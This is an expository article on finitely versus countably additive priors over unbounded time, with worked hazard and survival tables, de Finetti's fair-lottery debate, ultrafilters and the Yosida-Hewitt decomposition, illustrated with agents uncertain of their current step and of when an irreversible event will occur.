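# Finitely additive and countably additive priors over unbounded time

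## The question and the basic notions

A prior over unbounded time assigns probabilities to the steps of a sequence with no last step, before any evidence about them arrives. People use such priors to describe when a machine will fail, when an atom will decay or how long a process will run. Since the 1930s, mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed about which additivity rule these probabilities should obey. Under finite additivity, the weaker rule, the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of events and is part of standard probability theory. The two rules are equivalent over any fixed number of steps, but they can give different results for the whole sequence, and therefore for a claim such as "this will happen eventually".

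That claim matters to an agent that acts with no fixed last step. Take a robot arm that moves objects around a table. At any step it might push an object over the edge and out of reach, which it cannot undo. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested simulated robots on mishaps of this kind, including falling objects, burnt-out motors and torn cloth. On the table-top task, they compared unassisted arms with arms that were reset at intervals. As the target positions moved closer to the table's edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for the unassisted arms and stayed at zero for the arms with resets.

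Statisticians who study times to death or failure call a state that cannot be left "absorbing". Death is the standard example, used for instance in *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2025). Let T be the step at which the one-time irreversible event happens, with T = ∞ if it never does.

### Three unknown numbers

The agent can be unsure of T, of its horizon, and of which step it is at now. Its horizon is the number of steps that it will run or that its decisions take into account. Knowing one of these three numbers does not determine the others. An agent with a step counter and a scheduled stop after step 100 knows its horizon and its present step, but may know nothing about T. Without the counter, it might have a good estimate of T but no idea how near that step is. If T is 250, an agent that stops after step 100 never reaches the event.

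*1.5 Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, classifies planners by how far they look ahead. A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of steps. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of steps that is not set in advance, like a robot that must deliver coffee and plans only as far as the delivery. An infinite-horizon planner plans to go on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot upright, which must keep working even after the robot is stable.

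A run can therefore be unbounded without being infinite. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that flips a coin at each step and stops at the first heads. With a fair coin, it is still running after n steps with probability 1/2ⁿ. No number of steps is sure to be enough, but the run ends with probability 1.

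(In current writing on AI agents, "horizon" often means something else. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats "long-horizon" as a property of a task, the number of successive decisions it takes, and "time horizon" as a measure of ability: the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed rate of success.)

Open-ended runs are still rare. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), deployed agents mostly act within a single context window (the text a language model can take in at once) and then stop. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes a job that lasts for days and then ends from persistent operation, in which the agent's state carries over from one job and influences the next.

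An agent can also be ignorant of its horizon and its present step on a short run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for a stated time and set a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for the task. Forty-one runs reached the cutoff. *AgentTime* also asked agents how long a finished piece of work had taken. When time cues were removed from the record, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable 5.1. A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its context. These experiments measured time in minutes and hours, while the theory uses steps, but an agent that has lost its step counter is in much the same position.

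### Priors and conditioning

Bayesians represent the strength of a belief by a number between 0 and 1, which philosophers call a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses "prior" to mean the credences someone has before acquiring the new evidence in question. The step probability for T is the probability, judged at the start, that the event happens at exactly step n. For example, suppose an agent's prior assigns probability 1/4 to step 1, 1/8 to step 2, 1/16 to step 3, and so on, halving each time.

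The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

In the example, the event falls within the first three steps with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16. Given that it does, the probability that it comes at step 2 is 1/8 divided by 7/16, or 2/7. P(B) must be positive because the ratio is undefined when P(B) is zero.

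Updating by conditioning means adopting these conditional probabilities as one's new credences once B turns out to be true. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they total 1 again. Suppose that step 1 passes safely. Setting the probability of "T = 1" to zero leaves a total of 3/4, so the agent multiplies everything else by 4/3. The probability of "T = 2" rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and that of "T = 3" from 1/16 to 1/12. Step 2 is still twice as probable as step 3, since the evidence gives no reason to favour either over the other.

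### The two additivity rules

Finite additivity is the rule that the agent has been using all along. The event cannot happen both at step 1 and at step 2, so the probability that it happens at one or the other is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Repeating the addition gives the probability for any finite number of steps. For the halving prior,

P(T ≤ n) = 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹,

which is 7/16 for n = 3 and creeps up towards 1/2 as n grows.

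Countable additivity allows the same addition over an infinite list. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are mutually exclusive, then the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …, the limit of the running totals. The events "T = 1", "T = 2", "T = 3", … are mutually exclusive, and together they make up the event that T is finite. So the probability that the event ever happens must be 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, and the probability of "never" is the other 1/2.

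Countable additivity makes sense only if the infinite combination of events itself has a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) therefore pairs it with a stronger condition on the family of events. The family must contain the union of any infinite sequence of its members, whereas finite additivity requires only that it contain the union of any two.

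### Hazard and survival

Step probabilities are judgments from the start of the run. An agent in the middle of a run that has gone safely so far needs a different number, the hazard: the probability that the event happens at step n, given that it has not happened before. The survival probability is the probability that the event has not happened by the end of step n. Write p(n) for the step probability, h(n) for the hazard and S(n) for the survival probability, with S(0) = 1 because nothing can have happened before the first step. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks*, whose subject is clinical trials that check on patients at intervals, set out the relations:

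- h(n) = P(T = n | T ≥ n)
- S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))
- p(n) = h(n) × S(n − 1)

*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) explains the product in the second line by taking one step at a time. The probability of surviving step 1 is 1 − h(1). For someone who has survived step 1, the probability of surviving step 2 is 1 − h(2). The probability of surviving both is therefore (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2)), and each later step adds one more factor.

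Here are the first four steps of the halving prior. The middle columns are calculated from the step probabilities, and the last column recovers those probabilities from the hazards.

| Step n | Step probability p(n) | Survival S(n) = S(n − 1) − p(n) | Hazard h(n) = p(n) / S(n − 1) | Check: h(n) × S(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 | (1/4) / 1 = 1/4 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8 | (1/8) / (3/4) = 1/6 | 1/6 × 3/4 = 1/8 |
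| 3 | 1/16 | 5/8 − 1/16 = 9/16 | (1/16) / (5/8) = 1/10 | 1/10 × 5/8 = 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 9/16 − 1/32 = 17/32 | (1/32) / (9/16) = 1/18 | 1/18 × 9/16 = 1/32 |

We can compute the survival column from the hazards alone by multiplying together one minus each hazard. After four steps this gives 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 × 17/18 = 17/32. At step 3 the hazard is 1/10, but the step probability is only 1/16. The step probability is lower because it includes the 3/8 chance that the event happens before step 3, while the hazard is conditional on the event not having happened yet.

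Every entry in the table involves finitely many steps, so finite additivity is enough. Someone who rejects countable additivity can accept every number in the table and extend it by any finite number of rows.

### What is in dispute

The dispute is whether the step probabilities must add up to the probability that the event ever happens.

In the example they add up to 1/2. An agent that accepts countable additivity must therefore give "the event happens at some step" a probability of exactly 1/2. Under finite additivity alone, 1/2 is only a minimum. The event happens eventually if it happens within the first n steps, so the probability of "eventually" is at least 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n, and hence at least 1/2. A second agent could agree with the first on every row of the table and still give 3/4 to "eventually" and 1/4 to "never". Its extra 1/4 belongs to no particular step. For every n,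 the agent assigns that 1/4 to the event happening after step n, but still at some finite step.

Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, proves that there is a finitely additive probability under which an event has probability 0 at each trial but probability 1 of happening at some trial. For every n, the first occurrence then comes after trial n with probability 1. On any question that finitely many trials can settle, this probability agrees with the ordinary model in which the event never happens. The proof shows that such a probability exists but does not construct one, and it depends on the axiom of choice or something similarly non-constructive. The second agent's prior is the first agent's prior with half of the weight on "never" moved to a probability of this kind.

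A probability that is finitely but not countably additive is called "merely finitely additive", for example in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026). *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) points out that if countable additivity fails, some infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities covers every case but has probabilities that add up to less than 1. For the second agent, the list is "step 1", "step 2", "step 3" and so on, together with "never". The probabilities of the steps add up to 1/2 and "never" has probability 1/4, so the total is 3/4.

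The same question can be put in terms of the survival probabilities in the table, which fall towards 1/2 as the number of steps grows. With countable additivity, that limit is the probability that the event never happens. Without it, the limit may also include some probability that the event happens, but later than any given step.

Some commonly used formulas rely on an unstated assumption of countable additivity. *Continuous and discrete-time survival prediction with neural networks* writes the survival probability as the sum of all the later step probabilities. This is correct if the event is certain to happen at some step and countable additivity holds. In the example, the formula fails even for the first agent, who gives probability 1/2 to "never". Survival past step 3 has probability 9/16, but the later step probabilities add up to only 1/16. Both agents can safely calculate the probability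 of survival past step n as 1 minus the sum of the first n step probabilities.

The disagreement disappears when the step probabilities add up to 1, as they do for the coin-flipping agent, because no probability is left to place beyond the named steps. It remains for the other two unknown numbers. Whether the probabilities that the agent stops after exactly 1 step, exactly 2 steps and so on must add up to the probability that it ever stops depends on whether countable additivity is assumed. The agent is certainly at some step now, so under countable additivity the probabilities of "this is step 1", "this is step 2" and so on must add up to 1. Under finite additivity alone they may add up to less, even to zero, as in the fair lottery over all the positive integers described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery*.

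## Kolmogorov's axiom and de Finetti's fair lottery

Countable additivity became part of standard probability theory through a book that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. The book begins with five axioms for finite combinations of events, including finite additivity. In the second chapter, which introduces infinite collections of events, Kolmogorov added a sixth, the axiom of continuity. It says that if each event in a sequence includes the next and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities must tend to zero.

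An agent may not know which step it is at. The events "the step number is above 1", "the step number is above 2" and so on form a decreasing sequence with an empty intersection, because no step number is above every n. The axiom of continuity therefore requires the probability that the agent is past step n to approach zero as n grows. Finite additivity alone allows this probability to stay at 0.1, or even at 1, for every n.

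Given the other five axioms, continuity is equivalent to countable additivity, as Vovk notes. To get from continuity to countable additivity, suppose that A happens exactly when one of the mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, A₃, … happens. Let Rₙ be the event that one of those after Aₙ happens. By finite additivity,

P(A) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ).

The events R₁, R₂, R₃, … shrink, and no outcome belongs to all of them, so by continuity P(Rₙ) tends to zero and the other terms add up to P(A) in the limit. Someone who accepts only finite additivity agrees with the equation but allows the remainder P(Rₙ) to have a positive limit.

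Kolmogorov had an empirical argument for the first five axioms. If two mutually exclusive events occur 30 and 20 times in 100 trials, then one or the other occurs 50 times, so probabilities that stand for frequencies should add in the same way. He had no such argument for the sixth axiom. He wrote that its empirical meaning was almost impossible to explain, because any observable random process yields only finitely many events, and infinite collections of events appear only in idealised models of the process. He called it arbitrary to consider only models that satisfy the sixth axiom, but defended the restriction on the ground that researchers in very different areas had found it useful.

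### De Finetti and Savage

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had rejected countable additivity before Kolmogorov's book appeared. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, dates the change of mind to the second half of 1929, when de Finetti was 23 and working on random functions of time. De Finetti published a paper on limits in probability theory in 1930, and some of its examples rely on the fact that a sequence of countably additive probabilities can have a limit that is only finitely additive. For instance, a prior that spreads its weight equally over the first n steps is countably additive for every n, but as n grows the probability of each particular step falls to zero while the total stays at 1.

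The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet objected, and the two debated the question in four published notes. De Finetti mainly argued that anyone who asserts a property of probability should prove it from a stated view of what probability is. He regarded probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by the prices at which the person would accept bets, finitely many at a time. This view implies finite additivity but not countable additivity.

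The American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage agreed with de Finetti in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derives a person's probabilities from preferences among acts. He thought it "a little better not to assume countable additivity as a postulate" and preferred to treat countable additivity as a special hypothesis for particular contexts. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, finds two mathematical reasons behind Savage's preference and considers both inconclusive.

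One was that Savage wanted every set of possible states to have a probability. He believed that no countably additive extension of ordinary length could achieve this on the real line. Liu replies that this depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts, since in 1970 Robert Solovay described a model in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. The problem does not arise for beliefs about a step number, because any list of step probabilities that totals 1 gives a probability to every set of steps by addition.

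The other reason was that no countably additive prior is uniform over the whole numbers. Liu points out that Savage had called it "flagrantly ad hoc" to postulate that the possible states can be divided into any number of equally probable parts. But Savage objected to requiring such divisions, while the argument from uniform priors depends only on allowing them.

Countable additivity is not always the better choice by Kolmogorov's own test, usefulness. In 1965 Savage and Lester Dubins used finite additivity to prove that a gambler who must reach a target in an unfair game does best by staking as much as possible each time. A countably additive proof came only in 1971, according to Bingham's *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity* (2010).

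### No countably additive prior treats all steps alike

Suppose every step number has the same probability p. If p is greater than 0, choose a whole number N larger than 1/p. By finite additivity, the first N steps have a total probability of N × p, which is impossible because it is more than 1. So p must be 0. Countable additivity then gives "the agent is at some step" a probability of 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, although it is certain. So no countably additive prior is uniform over the step numbers.

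Only the last part of the proof uses countable additivity. De Finetti accepted the first part, gave every step probability p = 0, and kept the total probability at 1.

The same difficulty does not arise for a point chosen at random between 0 and 1. Each point also has probability zero, but there are too many points to list, and countable additivity adds probabilities only over collections of events that can be listed. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, conclude that the additivity rule should match the size of the space, with countable additivity for the uncountable interval and finite additivity for the countable whole numbers.

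### The case for a fair lottery

De Finetti imagined a lottery with one ticket for each positive whole number, in which nobody knows anything that favours one ticket over another. In a lottery with 90 tickets, this would be a good reason to give every ticket the same probability, and de Finetti saw no reason to treat the infinite lottery differently. An agent that has lost its step counter and has no other evidence about the time is in the same position as someone who holds a ticket without knowing its number.

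De Finetti also objected to the non-uniform priors that countable additivity requires. If the step probabilities add up to 1, their running total must pass 0.99 at some step N, so the agent has to be 99 per cent sure that it is no further than step N. With step probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, N is only 7. A flatter prior can raise N to a million or a billion, but N is always finite. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, quotes de Finetti's complaint that the rule makes people assign "practically the entire probability" to a finite, perhaps arbitrary, set of possibilities. De Finetti thought that a formal rule of consistency should not force someone to hold such an opinion without evidence.

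This property also causes trouble in game theory. In a game where two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, any countably additive strategy puts almost all of its weight below some number, so the opponent can almost always win by naming a larger one. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use finitely additive random strategies. They argue that the choice between finite and countable additivity depends on how the probabilities are used, and that finite additivity is better for games with infinitely many actions.

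The most common objection to the lottery is that nobody could run it. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach wrote in 1993 that any actual process for selecting a whole number would favour numbers near the start of the sequence. Liu illustrates this with 2⁷⁷²³²⁹¹⁷ − 1, then the largest known prime, which has more than 23 million digits. Before its discovery, hardly any selection process could have given it the same chance as 1729. The objection also has some force for a machine, because reaching a very high step number takes a very long run, and hardware wears out.

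The philosopher Jon Williamson answered in 1999 that the objection is about physical chances, while the lottery is about degrees of belief. In Bartha's example of the difference, someone picks one of two coins that look the same. One lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. You know that the chosen coin is biased, but your degree of belief in heads should still be 1/2. Similarly, for every mechanism that favours step 5 over step 5,000, there is a possible mechanism with their probabilities swapped. A person who knows nothing about the mechanism might weight these equally.

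Bartha does not think this settles the question, because anyone who doubts that tickets deserve equal treatment can doubt it for mechanisms too. But the reply does show that an agent can have unbiased beliefs about the outcome of a biased mechanism. Knowledge that hardware wears out is different because it is evidence about the step number itself, so an agent that has it is no longer in de Finetti's situation. Howson later came to agree with de Finetti, and in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) he calls de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity compelling.

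### Natural density

When every single step has probability zero, the usual way to find what a uniform prior gives to larger sets of steps starts from finite lotteries. In a fair lottery over the first n steps, a set's probability is the fraction of those steps that belong to it. If that fraction approaches a limit as n grows, number theorists call the limit the natural density of the set.

Among the first n steps, the share of even steps is exactly 1/2 when n is even and differs from 1/2 by 1/(2n) when n is odd, so the even steps have density 1/2. Multiples of ten have density 1/10. Any finite set has density 0, because its count stops growing as n increases. Some infinite sets also have density 0, such as the square numbers, since the first n steps contain about √n of them and √n/n tends to 0.

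Other sets have no density at all. Take the steps whose number begins with the digit 1, which are 1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199 and so on. Counting them gives these shares:

| First n steps | Steps that begin with 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 19 | 11 | 0.579 |
| 99 | 11 | 0.111 |
| 199 | 111 | 0.558 |
| 999 | 111 | 0.111 |
| 1,999 | 1,111 | 0.556 |

The share returns to exactly 1/9 just before each power of ten. It then climbs while every new step begins with 1, and its successive peaks approach 5/9. The swings do not shrink to zero, so the share has no limit.

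If an agent declines to give such sets a probability, it may have a probability for each of two claims but none for the claim that both are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two sets that both have density 1/2: the odd numbers, and every n for which n plus its number of digits is even. The numbers in both sets are the odd numbers with an odd number of digits, and their share of the first N numbers never settles to a limit as N grows.

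### Free ultrafilters

To give every set of steps a probability, the agent has to decide what to do when the shares have no limit. Looking only at n = 9, 99, 999 and so on would give the steps whose numbers begin with 1 a probability of 1/9, while n = 19, 199, 1,999 and so on would give 5/9. Other choices of n can give any value in between. But the agent must choose for all sets at once, so that the probabilities remain finitely additive.

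A free ultrafilter makes all of these choices together. It is a collection of sets of whole numbers, and one can think of its members as the sets of n that count. Wenmackers and Horsten (2010), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, give four conditions:

- The empty set is not in the collection.
- If two sets are in the collection, so is their overlap.
- For every set, either the set or its complement is in the collection.
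- The complement of every finite set is in the collection.

For a set A, the values of n split into those at which the share of A is below 1/2 and those at which it is at least 1/2. These two sets of n are complements, so exactly one of them is in the collection. If it is the first, the probability of A lies between 0 and 1/2. Otherwise it lies between 1/2 and 1. Repeatedly halving the range in the same way narrows it to a single number, which is the probability that the collection gives A.

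If the shares of A have an ordinary limit, the procedure returns that limit, so this prior agrees with natural density. It is also finitely additive, because at every n the share of the union of two non-overlapping sets is the sum of their shares, and the limits add in the same way.

However, nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. Mathematicians prove that one exists with the axiom of choice or a somewhat weaker principle, and the proof does not specify which sets are in it. Constructing the prior another way would not avoid this because, as Kerkvliet and Meester point out, one cannot prove in set theory without any form of choice that there is a finitely additive probability on all sets of whole numbers that gives zero to each single number. This matters for an agent that has to compute its beliefs, since it can calculate the probability of an even step but can only stipulate the probability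 of a step whose number begins with 1.

### Many uniform priors

Requiring all steps to be equally probable leaves the probabilities of many sets undetermined, even simple ones. Suppose someone lists the steps in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. In this order, the share of even steps tends to 1/3. Each single step still has probability zero, so the steps remain equally probable. Wenmackers and Horsten conclude that the labels in an infinite lottery cannot be neutral as they are in a finite one. If relabelling the tickets never changed a probability, the even numbers, the odd numbers and all the numbers together would have the same probability, which contradicts finite additivity.

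This weakens de Finetti's appeal to symmetry, since a person with no information about the tickets also has no reason to prefer one way of numbering them. Time steps, unlike lottery tickets, have a definite order, which gives some reason to use natural density.

Joseph Kadane and Anthony O'Hagan studied uniform priors on the whole numbers in 1995. They proved a test for whether probabilities assigned to some sets of whole numbers can be extended to all such sets, and Vovk's proof relies on it. In 2007 Oliver Schirokauer and Kadane compared three definitions of "uniform", which Bingham summarises. The weakest requires that, for every positive whole number m, the set of numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by m has probability 1/m. A stronger definition requires that the probability of a set stay the same when every member increases by one. The strongest requires that the probability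 of a set equal its natural density whenever that density exists.

Schirokauer and Kadane showed that the definitions are not equivalent, and simple examples illustrate the differences. The first uses the numbers of the form k! + k, which are 2, 4, 9, 28, 125 and so on. From some point on, their remainders on division by any m repeat in a cycle. A limit of equal weights on the first n of them, as n grows, therefore satisfies the weakest definition. But it gives this set probability 1 and the same set moved one step later probability 0. The second example is the set made up of runs of k consecutive steps starting at 10ᵏ, for every k. This set has density 0. A limit of equal weights on these longer and longer runs gives every set the same probability after it is moved by one step, yet it gives this set probability 1.

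Even the strongest definition leaves a lot of freedom. We can spread the weight equally over the steps from 10ᵏ to 2 × 10ᵏ − 1 and take a limit as k grows. This agrees with natural density whenever a set has one, but it gives probability 1 to the steps that begin with the digit 1, because every step in these blocks does. If we use the blocks from 2 × 10ᵏ to 10ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 instead, the steps that begin with 1 have probability 0.

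Kerkvliet and Meester propose a further condition, weak thinnability, that rules out both of these priors. Its main idea is that a uniform prior should also look uniform within a subset. For example, if we renumber the even steps so that step 2 becomes 1, step 4 becomes 2 and so on, the even steps whose new number begins with 1 should have half the probability of all the steps whose original number begins with 1. The first block prior gives the latter probability 1, so it should give those even steps probability 1/2. It gives them 0 instead, because their original numbers begin with 2 or 3.

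With two more technical conditions, this fixes the probability of many sets that have no natural density, by giving step n a weight proportional to 1/n. The steps from 10ᵏ to 2 × 10ᵏ − 1 have a total weight of about ln 2, and all the steps from 10ᵏ up to the next power of ten have about ln 10. The steps that begin with 1 therefore have probability ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.301. This answer is principled if one accepts the new condition. But Kerkvliet and Meester also prove that their conditions determine unique probabilities only within a certain family of sets. Outside it, priors that satisfy all the conditions can assign different probabilities to the same set.

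### The Yosida-Hewitt theorem

An agent can mix an ordinary prior with a uniform one. A theorem that Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt published in 1952 implies that every finitely additive prior splits in exactly one way into a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part, either of which may be zero. For a prior on the step numbers, the purely finitely additive part assigns zero to every finite set of steps, so all its weight lies beyond any given step.

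The proof for step numbers is short. Let P be the prior, and for any set A let C(A) be the sum of the probabilities of the single steps in A. Then C is countably additive by construction. Let D(A) = P(A) − C(A) be the remainder. D(A) cannot be negative, because P(A) is at least the total for any finite number of steps in A, and therefore at least the limit of those totals, which is C(A). D is finitely additive because P and C are. For a finite set, P(A) and C(A) are equal, so D(A) is zero. The split is unique because D is zero on single steps, so C must equal P on each of them.

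Suppose an agent puts weight 0.9 on a prior with step probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and weight 0.1 on a uniform prior that agrees with natural density. Its probabilities for the present step are then as follows.

| Claim about the present step | Countably additive part | Purely finitely additive part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is step 1 | 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| It is one of the first ten | 0.9 × 1023/1024 ≈ 0.899 | 0 | ≈ 0.899 |
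| It is even | 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 | 0.35 |
| It is a multiple of ten | 0.9 × 1/1023 ≈ 0.001 | 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 | ≈ 0.011 |
| It is after step 1,000 | less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.1 | ≈ 0.1 |

The probabilities of the individual steps add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent is past step 1,000, and the probability that the agent is past step n also tends to 0.1 as n grows. Most of the probability that the agent is at a multiple of ten comes from the part of the prior that assigns probability zero to each particular multiple of ten.

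(The economist Maxwell Stinchcombe uses the same kind of mixture with weights of 1/2 and 1/2. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, suggests thinking of the missing weight as belonging to extra, ideal points that one can add to the whole numbers. On the larger space, the prior becomes countably additive.)

### Improper priors

Statisticians often express ignorance with an improper prior instead. It gives every step the same positive weight, say 1, so the weights add up to infinity. Within any finite set of steps, it behaves like a fair lottery. If the agent learns that it is in the first 100 steps, each of them has probability 1/100.

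Such a prior can also become an ordinary one when evidence comes in. Suppose the agent gets a signal that has probability 1/2ⁿ at step n. Multiplying each weight by this probability gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. With a uniform finitely additive prior, the usual formula gives no answer. This prior puts all its weight beyond any given step, and the signal's probability approaches zero at later steps, so the signal's overall probability is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero.

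Before any such evidence arrives, though, an improper prior provides very little information. The weight of the even steps and the total weight are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined without an added rule such as natural density. Bingham also mentions the marginalisation paradox, in which two statisticians with the same model and the same improper prior reach incompatible conclusions because one uses the full data and the other uses only the relevant part. An improper prior is therefore useful as a step in a calculation, but hard to interpret as a description of the agent's beliefs about unbounded time. Bartha's own solution to the lottery has a similar limit. Bartha keeps the judgment that any two tickets are equally likely but drops the assumption that each ticket has a probability of its own.

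### Infinitesimal probabilities

Wenmackers and Horsten want every ticket to have some chance of winning, so they give each one an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number is like that, so they use a larger number system, which they build with a free ultrafilter.

Each set of steps has a sequence that counts how many of its members are among the first 1, 2, 3, … steps. For the even steps, the sequence starts 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. Each sequence represents a single number, and two sequences represent the same number if the positions at which they agree form a set in the ultrafilter. The sequence for all the steps is 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which represents an infinite number that Wenmackers and Horsten call α. The probability of a set is its number divided by α. The set that contains only step 7 has the sequence 0, 0, 0,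 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, which represents 1 because it differs from 1, 1, 1, … in only finitely many places. So step 7 has probability 1/α, and so does every other step.

This respects the intuition that a possible ticket should be more probable than an impossible one. It also restores a kind of additivity over infinite collections. Countable additivity does not apply, because an ordinary infinite sum of these numbers has no value, but Wenmackers and Horsten prove a substitute in which the sum runs over a list that continues past all the ordinary whole numbers.

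The probabilities again depend on an ultrafilter that nobody can specify. Even steps have probability exactly 1/2 if the set of even numbers is in the ultrafilter, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if the set of odd numbers is. Wenmackers and Horsten say that a different ultrafilter changes probabilities only by infinitesimal amounts, which is right for sets with a natural density. But the set of steps whose numbers begin with the digit 1 has no natural density, and its probability can be near 1/9 under one ultrafilter and near 5/9 under another.

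Rounding every probability to the nearest real number gives the finitely additive prior that the same ultrafilter defines. An agent that ignores infinitesimal differences in its decisions would therefore behave like an agent with that prior. Infinitesimals help distinguish possible events from impossible ones, but they do not change how much probability lies beyond any step that can be named.

### Must an ignorant agent be uniform?

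All of these proposals assume that an agent with no information would want to treat all tickets equally. Williamson denied that it has to. On this view, someone who knows nothing about the winning ticket may adopt a uniform prior if no other rule forbids it, but may just as well assign the tickets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Someone who chooses the second prior is not ignoring any evidence, because there is none. Liu adds that people who invoke symmetry or open-mindedness still have to explain why a rational decision-maker must obey these principles.

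The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that ignorance requires a uniform prior. That position would be hard to defend anyway, because "uniform" has several meanings. A prior can agree with natural density wherever a density exists and still give the steps whose numbers begin with 1 any probability from 0 to 1. Weak thinnability fixes a single value, but ignorance alone does not require anyone to accept that condition. An agent that prefers a countably additive prior can adopt one without treating its lack of symmetry as a defect.

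Countable additivity, taken as a rule for all rational belief, forbids every uniform prior on the step numbers. To show that the rule is too strong, de Finetti needs only that one rational agent could treat the steps alike, not that every rational agent must. A defender of the rule has to show that this agent is making a mistake, and Williamson tried to do so with an argument about infinitely many bets.

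## The probability of an irreversible event at each step

De Finetti's lottery concerns the agent's current step. The choice between finite and countable additivity also affects the agent's beliefs about T, the step at which the irreversible event happens (infinite if it never does).

### Step probabilities tend to zero under both rules

Suppose k steps each have a step probability of at least ε. By finite additivity, the event happens at one of them with probability at least k × ε. That probability cannot be more than 1, so k is at most 1/ε. For example, at most 100 steps can have a step probability of 0.01 or more, and after the last of them every step probability is below 0.01. The same argument works for any positive threshold, so p(n) tends to zero as n grows.

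The running total p(1) + … + p(n) never falls and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit L under both rules. As with the halving prior, the probability that the event ever happens must equal L under countable additivity but may be higher under finite additivity alone. In general,

L + G + P(T = ∞) = 1,

where G is the probability that the event happens at some finite step but later than any step that can be named. G is the weight that the Yosida-Hewitt theorem separates from the ordinary part of the prior. Countable additivity requires G to be zero.

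### The hazard need not tend to zero

The hazard at step n is p(n) divided by S(n − 1), the probability of surviving until then. The hazard need not tend to zero when the step probabilities do, because S(n − 1) may shrink just as fast as p(n).

With a constant hazard of 0.001, the step probability at step n is 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.001 at step 1, about 0.00037 at step 1,000 and about 0.000000045 at step 10,000. An agent that reaches step 10,000 safely faces the same hazard there as it did at step 1. The step probability is lower only because the agent is unlikely to get that far. It survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 10,000 steps with probability of about 0.00005.

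According to *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023), some discrete-time methods estimate the hazard and others estimate the step probabilities directly. The difference matters when reading a survival model's output, because falling step probabilities do not show that a machine is getting safer. They would have to fall eventually even if the machine were wearing out.

The inference is valid if the survival probability stays above some positive number s. The hazard is then at most p(n)/s, which tends to zero.

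### When survival stays above zero

A falling hazard does not guarantee that the survival probability stays positive. If every hazard is below 1, the exact condition is that the hazards have a finite sum:

Let h(n) be the probability that the event happens at step n, given that it has not happened before, and suppose every h(n) is less than 1. The probability that the event has not happened by the end of step n is S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(n)). As n grows, S(n) has a positive limit exactly when h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + … is finite.

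First suppose that the sum is infinite. For any number x, 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Multiplying these bounds together gives

S(n) ≤ e^−(h(1) + … + h(n)),

and the right-hand side tends to zero.

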